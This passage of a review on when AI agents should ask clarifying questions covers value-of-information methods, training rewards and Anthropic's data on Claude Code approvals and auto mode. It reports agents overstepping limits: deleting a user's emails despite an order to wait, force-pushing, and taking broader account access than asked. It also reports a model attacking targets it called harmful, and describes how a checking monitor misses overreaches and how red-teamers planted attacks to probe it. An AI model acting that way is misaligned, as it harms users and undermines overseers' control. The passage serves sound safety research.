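| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on whole conversations | 36.8% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the other two versions, but the table shows gains of only 1.8 to 4 points. A comparison on the document task is more informative. Rewarding only the immediate reply worked less well there than looking ahead.

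They also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The model offered suggestions as well as questions, so the questions may account for only part of these improvements.

### REVOIR: working out whether to ask

A model can also decide whether to ask without any special training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR, which applies the value-of-information calculation to ordinary conversation. A language model supplies all the numbers. For an ambiguous question, REVOIR works as follows:

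1. It lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It scales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and estimates how well that answer would serve a user with each of the five meanings. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each question, it imagines how a user with each meaning would reply, revises its probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, minus the burden of the messages, is the value of asking.
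4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer. If it asks, it repeats the process after the reply.

The researchers treat a message as no burden up to a set number of words, after which the burden rises steadily with length. They chose these limits themselves and didn't measure how much reading or writing bothers people.

#### Counting corrections as information

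Most earlier methods assume that the conversation ends when the agent answers. REVOIR can take into account that the user may reject the answer and explain what was wrong, which gives the agent another chance to answer.

The parcel robot shows how much difference this makes. It is 60% sure that the parcel should go to the user's home. If it asks first, the result is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by asking. If it drives to the home and the user redirects it if that is wrong, the result is worth 1 − 0.4d on average, where d is the value lost by a correction, including the second trip. Asking is better only if c is less than 0.4d. If c is 0.1, the robot should set off without asking unless d is more than 0.25.

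In this calculation, the robot's action also tests what the user wants. That works well for drafting an email, which the user can easily reject, but not for leaving medicine on a hot doorstep, where it may spoil.

#### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several screen versions. One language model played the user, and another language-model judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly scored 0.49. An agent that could see the correct answer and only had to reword it scored 0.62, so asking questions could improve the score only a little.

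Averaged over seven limits on message length, REVOIR asked 4.2 questions when its answer was final and 2.0 when the user could correct it. Even counting those corrections, the user had to step in only 3.3 times.

The full calculation was not always worth the extra computation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to reason step by step and choose its own next action. When answers were final, ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, while REVOIR scored 0.544 with about the same number but processed more than six times as much text. REVOIR's advantage appeared when users could make corrections. One REVOIR setting then scored 0.569 with 2.7 questions and corrections, while ReAct scored 0.568 with 5.1.

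#### Results on household tasks

The other test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent prepares breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Some versions had the preference profiles of other users as examples. These are the results for users whose own profiles were not among the examples:

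| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When the examples in the prompt included the user's own profile, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model and 52.1% for the model that always asked. Without that profile, REVOIR satisfied 56%, which is the fairer figure because the right profile wasn't already in the prompt. In both cases, it asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model.

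REVOIR outperformed the always-asking agent only when it had the examples, which the always-asking agent didn't have. Without them, REVOIR performed only as well as that agent, though it asked a tenth as many questions.

How the agent represents its guesses mattered at least as much as the calculation. In the version shown in the table, the model separately estimates the probability that the user has each possible preference. In another version, it weighs a few complete preference profiles against each other. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. The first version's prompt also listed topics to consider, such as condiments, drinks and portion sizes, which probably helped the model find the right questions.

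#### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason more before replying. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini on the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends.

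The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether they need more information. This fits the training problem Zhang and colleagues describe. But all three models are small and inexpensive, and the largest models may behave differently.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from several versions instead of asking which one the user meant. The judge took no points off for length, which favored this approach, but a short list is often a sensible reply. Like the week view in Horvitz's scheduling program, it is useful whichever meaning the user had in mind. This approach doesn't work when an agent has to choose a single action, such as a robot that has one parcel and two possible addresses.

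#### One step ahead, with simulated users

REVOIR evaluates one question at a time and assumes that it will act after the reply. It can miss a question that is useful only together with another, such as the question about the limit on rides in Ask2Decide.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. In one test, the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well, even though its own model of the user didn't account for such replies.

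Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had people read some of the conversations and imagine being the user. These readers agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of these 10 answers sounded satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An agent that relies on corrections would get none from a person who accepted such an answer. It would take the acceptance as approval, as the parcel robot does when its user is too polite to complain.

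### Training models to get informative answers

Other researchers reward a model during training for the information its questions obtain. Li and colleagues found that models merely prompted to ask questions do so too often or too vaguely. They developed a training method, CIGAsk, with separate rewards for how and when to ask.

The reward for how to ask compares the probability of the correct answer y with and without the user's reply u:

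reward = log P(y | conversation with u) − log P(y | conversation without u).

A fixed copy of the model calculates both probabilities. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the request, and the model answers incorrectly. The trained model asks which period the user means. The user replies 2019, which makes the correct figure much more likely, so this question receives a higher reward.

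The reward for when to ask uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asks about a clear one. It gets nothing for answering a clear request directly, so it can't earn this reward by never asking.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and then removed each reward in turn. The test used questions about financial tables, and the score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

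| Training | Answer score | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Only the reward for how to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The reward for informative questions improved the model's questions, but the model needed a separate incentive to ask often. These are single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

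The model also asks about 26% of clear requests, which is a lot because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test, the model would ask about 14 ambiguous and 22 clear requests in every hundred, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

#### Adding a specialist to an agent

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work alongside a larger agent in simulated customer service. After each of the agent's actions, the small model can ask the customer a question or stay silent. Its reward is the increase in the probability it gives to a written description of what the customer really wants. The reward is zero if it stays silent and can be negative if the exchange is distracting.

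During training, the simulated customer gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the customer had been more helpful, the model could have earned rewards for asking vague questions.

Averaged over five agents, the trained model raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger but untrained model, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the agents completed 23.0%. The trained model's advantage varied a good deal between agents. When the agent was DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models led to almost the same success rate (39.7% and 39.6%), but the trained one asked about a quarter as many questions.

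Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language-model judge rated as good. On retail tasks, the kind used in training, this worked as well as the information reward. On airline tasks, which were new to the model, the success rate was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information reward and 14.3% with no questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, but the result suggests that rewarding questions for sounding good is risky.

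As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or declined. They suggest that extra exchanges distract the agent.

Both training methods reward information about the task. CIGAsk measures progress toward the correct answer, and Deng and colleagues measure progress toward the customer's goal. Neither rewards the model for finding out which wrapping paper the customer prefers. Both also need someone to write down the right answer before training starts, so they can't reward a model for uncovering a wish that nobody had recorded.

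### Is useful information better than less uncertainty?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They built a version of REVOIR, called REIGN, that has the same guesses, questions and message costs but tries to become more certain of what the user means, whether or not that improves the answer. These are averages over the seven message limits with Llama 3.1 8B:

| | REVOIR (value of information) | REIGN (information gain) |
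|---|---|---|
| **Answer is final** | | |
| Answer score | 0.546 | 0.531 |
| Questions | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| **User can correct the answer** | | |
| Answer score | 0.566 | 0.564 |
| Questions | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 1.3 | 1.4 |

When the answer was final, REVOIR scored 0.015 higher while asking a third fewer questions. That gain is about an eighth of the difference in score between answering directly and answering after seeing the correct answer. Part of it came from better questions, since REVOIR still scored about 0.01 higher in runs where both agents asked roughly the same number of questions (two, four or five).

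When users could make corrections, the scores were nearly equal, but REIGN required more than twice as many questions and corrections. It had no incentive to ask fewer questions, because a question can make an agent more certain even if a correction would have fixed the answer anyway.

Looking for useful information therefore helped mainly by making the agent stop asking questions at the right time. If questions had been no burden to the user, REIGN would have been nearly as good. The household test had no version that sought information gain, so its larger differences are not evidence about this comparison.

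#### When questions are expensive

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared a similar method with agents that ask until they reach a set level of confidence or have asked a set number of questions. In one test, the agent guesses which of 100 animals someone has in mind, or which of 15 diseases a patient has. A correct diagnosis earns ten times as much as a correct animal, and each question reduces the score. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

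| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asks until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asks until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asks five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asks until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asks nothing |

The researchers tried nine settings for the alternatives and used the best one at each cost, which a designer could not do without running the same tests. The value-of-information agent needed no such tuning. It also took the stakes into account and kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a confidence rule had stopped.

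At the two highest costs, though, it did worse than the best alternative. At 0.20, it would have done better by asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities would not expect to lose by asking, so this one probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' confidence was less accurate for diseases than for animals. They report that, across all their tasks, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

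A confidence rule is only a rough form of uncertainty reduction, so these larger differences don't measure the gap between value of information and information gain as cleanly as REVOIR and REIGN do.

#### A game where the two nearly agree

In some tasks, such as the game Battleship, almost everything an agent can learn is useful. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) studies language models that ask yes-or-no questions to find ships hidden on a Battleship grid. In one sampled game, Llama 4 Scout asked whether there was a ship in row A, although the answer would tell it nothing (an expected information gain of 0.00 bits). A version that chose questions by expected information gain asked about a vertical ship in row C, which was worth 0.51 bits. GPT-4o, without such help, asked a question worth 0.53 bits in its sampled example. These figures are single examples, not averages.

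Information gain is a sensible guide in Battleship because every ship counts toward winning. In most user requests, some of the unknown details don't matter, as the question about wrapping paper showed.

### Looking for information with no decision in view

An agent learning about a user for later may have no specific decision to guide its questions. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) studies this situation, in which the language model has to judge for itself what is worth knowing.

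De Lima and Yang compared these judgments across 11 publicly downloadable models. Each model rated whether 142 short arguments contained information worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. Their ratings often differed, and most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, one argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to pass policies. Several models gave it nearly the highest possible score for the topic of opposing collectivism, while others gave it almost zero.

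These differences added up in simulated interviews about a person's views. Every model chose from the same kind of options under the same rule, but the number of topics covered in 100 steps ranged from 23 to 45. Telling an agent to explore what it doesn't know about a user can therefore produce a broad survey with one model and a longer discussion of fewer topics with another.

Most of the models also didn't avoid repetition on their own. Qwen2.5 14B gave an average score of 0.89 to views very similar to ones the person had already confirmed, even with the earlier answers in its context. Adding to the prompt that repeated information was less valuable lowered the score to 0.26. Some of the smaller models kept rating repeated information highly even then.

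## Agents in use: what they do and what their developers tell them to do

The tests and experiments so far used tasks prepared by researchers. Companies that run agents can also study what happens when people use them for their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How often the agent asks

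In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more often on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can partly tell when it is unsure, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Claude Code also has a planning mode that may affect how often it asks. Harder tasks involve more decisions too, so even an agent that asked at random would probably ask more often during them.

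Not all of the stops were about what the user wanted. A Claude model sorted a sample of them by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's meaning |
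| To get passwords or other access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

About half of the stops (48%) therefore concerned the user's preferences or meaning. Another third concerned facts or access that the user could supply.

Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions). Asking a question instead of continuing to work might have prevented some of these interruptions, but only if the agent could notice what it was missing. Users changed their minds about the task in just 5% of interruptions.

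### How experienced users supervise

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or file change, unless the user turned this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

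Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and correct it when something goes wrong. REVOIR, the value-of-information method from the previous section, needed the fewest questions under this second arrangement, because a user's correction can replace a question. Letting the agent work and correcting it later suits programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it.

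Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more corrections. People who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

The pattern is similar among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, where people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, so people supervise individual actions less on tasks where the agent has more decisions to make.

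### Harms that nobody noticed

If a user doesn't interrupt, the agent may have done what the user wanted, or the user may not have noticed a mistake. Usage logs look the same in both cases, and someone reading them couldn't tell the parcel robot's polite user from a satisfied customer.

Logs also record the questions an agent asked but not the ones it should have asked. To find the missed questions, someone would have to know what each user wanted and compare it with what the agent did. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic from reading the underlying sessions, so the company relied on Claude's labels and couldn't tell whether some apparent financial trades were real or part of a test, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work.

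Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by business customers' agents to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The figure also leaves out reversible actions, which can do lasting damage if nobody notices them in time.

### Approval by reflex

Asking for permission protects users only if they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

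A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. Those answers can tell the agent much more. An answer can't carry more information than the agent's uncertainty about it beforehand, so these rejection rates set an upper limit for an agent that knows only the average rates:

| What the agent asks | Share rejected | Most an average answer can tell the agent |
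|---|---|---|
| May I run this command? | 3% | 0.19 bits |
| Shall I follow this plan? | 39% | 0.96 bits |

To see whether people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

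The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, we would expect the decline within sessions if people stop reading. The theorems on asking for help assume a mentor who never tires, but the testers had become much less careful by the 51st request.

A reflexive yes gives the agent almost no information because the person would have said yes to a dangerous command too. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous and users approve all the safe ones. After a yes from someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the chance that the command is dangerous falls from 1% to 0.87%. It falls to 0.95% if the person catches only 5%, and to 0.11% if the person catches 89%.

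An agent that treats every approval as a considered judgment will also draw the wrong conclusions about its user. If the user reflexively approves a hundred requests to delete temporary files, the agent might conclude that the user is relaxed about deletion in general. Asking more often makes this worse, because each request adds apparent evidence while reducing the user's attention to the next one.

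Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Replacing most of the questions

In response, Anthropic stopped sending most of these requests to the user. In auto mode, another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic introduced the mode as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and in August it began making the mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

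The system works roughly as follows:

1. It allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits within the project that the user can easily review.
2. A quick filter checks everything else and blocks an action if in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, the model considers the same case again with more careful reasoning.
4. If the action remains blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

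The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve something.

In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that it would have allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruptions.

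An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic reports that the checking model missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent used a force-push, a command that can overwrite earlier work. The checking model treated the user's request as permission for the force-push.

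Auto mode leaves another model to interpret what the user meant, and a vague request can mislead that model too, so uncertainty about the user's preferences remains. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. Users do get fewer approval requests, so they have more attention for the ones they still get.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

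Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot, in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it runs commands to delete nearly everything older than a certain date. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

Preference uncertainty doesn't seem to explain this. Yue had said what she wanted and told the agent to wait for her approval. An agent that looked for unclear points in her request might have asked which emails mattered to her, but it would have had no reason to doubt that it needed her approval before deleting any.

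Yue's explanation is that the inbox was too large for the agent to handle at once, so the software compressed the earlier part of the session and lost her instruction. She wasn't sure this fully explained what happened. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Windows Central reports that the agent later admitted violating her instruction, but this is weak evidence of what it had in memory at the time, since it would have learned what it had done wrong from her complaint.

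If her explanation is right, the agent no longer had the instruction when it began deleting. Nothing would have prompted it to ask, and agents in the earlier tests rarely asked when a constraint was missing. A stronger instruction to ask would not have helped if the software had dropped that as well. It is more reliable to keep the limit outside the conversation, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not delete them. This is close to Carey's argument that a shutdown button should depend on one small, verified part working.

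### When a question would have helped

Anthropic's accounts of its own agents include both unclear requests and clear ones. The last column of this table is a judgment based on what each user had said:

| Request | What the agent did or tried to do | Would a question have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches on the shared server | Yes, the user may have meant only local copies |
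| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | Yes, it may have been someone else's job |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Use a role with full control of the account | No, the user had already set the limit |
| Suggest which emails to delete, then wait (Yue) | Delete hundreds of emails | No, the user had already told it to wait |

In the first two cases, a short question would have taken the user a few seconds to answer and prevented a possibly irreversible mistake. In the billing case, the agent already had the information and still chose something broader, so asking "Do you want read-only access?" would only have got the same instruction again.

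An agent can also act against its own stated judgment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets in simulated replays of a security test, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Asking therefore helps an agent that doesn't know what the user wants, but not one that would ignore the answer. Training the second kind to ask more will make it look more considerate without making it safer. Developers need to know which problem they have, and they can't tell from a count of unwanted actions. They could check by asking the agent separately what the user had permitted, as the institute did with its question about harm. If an agent that has just overstepped answers correctly, that suggests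 it disregarded the user's wishes, provided that it had the same information when it acted.

### What the written rules say about doubt

OpenAI's published specification is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude. Both leave room for asking, going ahead and holding back, but they organize the choice differently. The table compares the 2025 editions of the Model Spec with the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026:

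| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | When appropriate, often alongside a first answer | Especially just before a destructive action |
| Go ahead | With a sturdy answer or a safe guess, stating any assumptions | On long tasks, while a question waits, keeping choices clear and reversible |
| Hold back | When acting for someone whose goals are unclear and a misunderstanding could do irreversible harm | When an action could be destructive |

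The Model Spec's advice on stating assumptions works well in conversation, because a user who reads "I assumed you meant 2019" can correct it immediately. The constitution's advice on long tasks covers cases where the user is away. The agent can leave a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and avoid steps that would be hard to undo.

Both sets of rules roughly agree with the value-of-information calculation. But a pause just before a destructive action, while it can save the user's files, comes too late to save an hour of work on the wrong goal. The experiments on timing showed that questions about the goal are worth most near the start. An agent therefore needs to ask about the goal early and confirm dangerous steps when it reaches them.

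OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to people's intentions and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to work out what people want. Under the revision, models should also be truthful about what they are uncertain of and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

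Using context can spare people questions they have already answered. If a user always books aisle seats, a travel agent doesn't need to ask each time. But an old answer may no longer apply, and an agent that relies on memory has no obvious occasion to find out.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the revision probably changes little about when a model should ask.

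Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. It describes stricter rules for its checking model, which treats anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, "Can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to fix it. This is a conservative approach, applied only to actions that could do damage. An agent would be very slow if a rule this strict covered every file it reads.

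### Who looks for the unclear cases

All these rules apply when a doubt has come up during a task. None of them tells the model to look for situations in which people's wishes are unclear, or to create such situations to see how people react.

Developers and outside testers do most of that searching. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. It built the set of 52 overreaches from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. This method finds real problems but misses any that nobody noticed.

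Others invent cases, as Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did when it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the checking model more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that, on attacks it had never seen, the revised version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

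These attacks test for dangerous actions more than for unclear human wishes. The stress tests of model specifications described earlier come closer to testing for unclear wishes. Like ReQueST's imagined cases, they let people examine a difficult situation before any agent acts in it.

Finding hard cases is only useful if someone then decides them. A worked example helps most when a sensible reader could have chosen either answer. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Model Spec because several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

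Developers can settle only the general cases. For example, they can require an agent told to "clean up" to get confirmation before including a shared server, and every user benefits from that rule. But they can't know in advance which of Yue's old emails she would miss, so the agent has to ask her at a time when she is likely to read the question.
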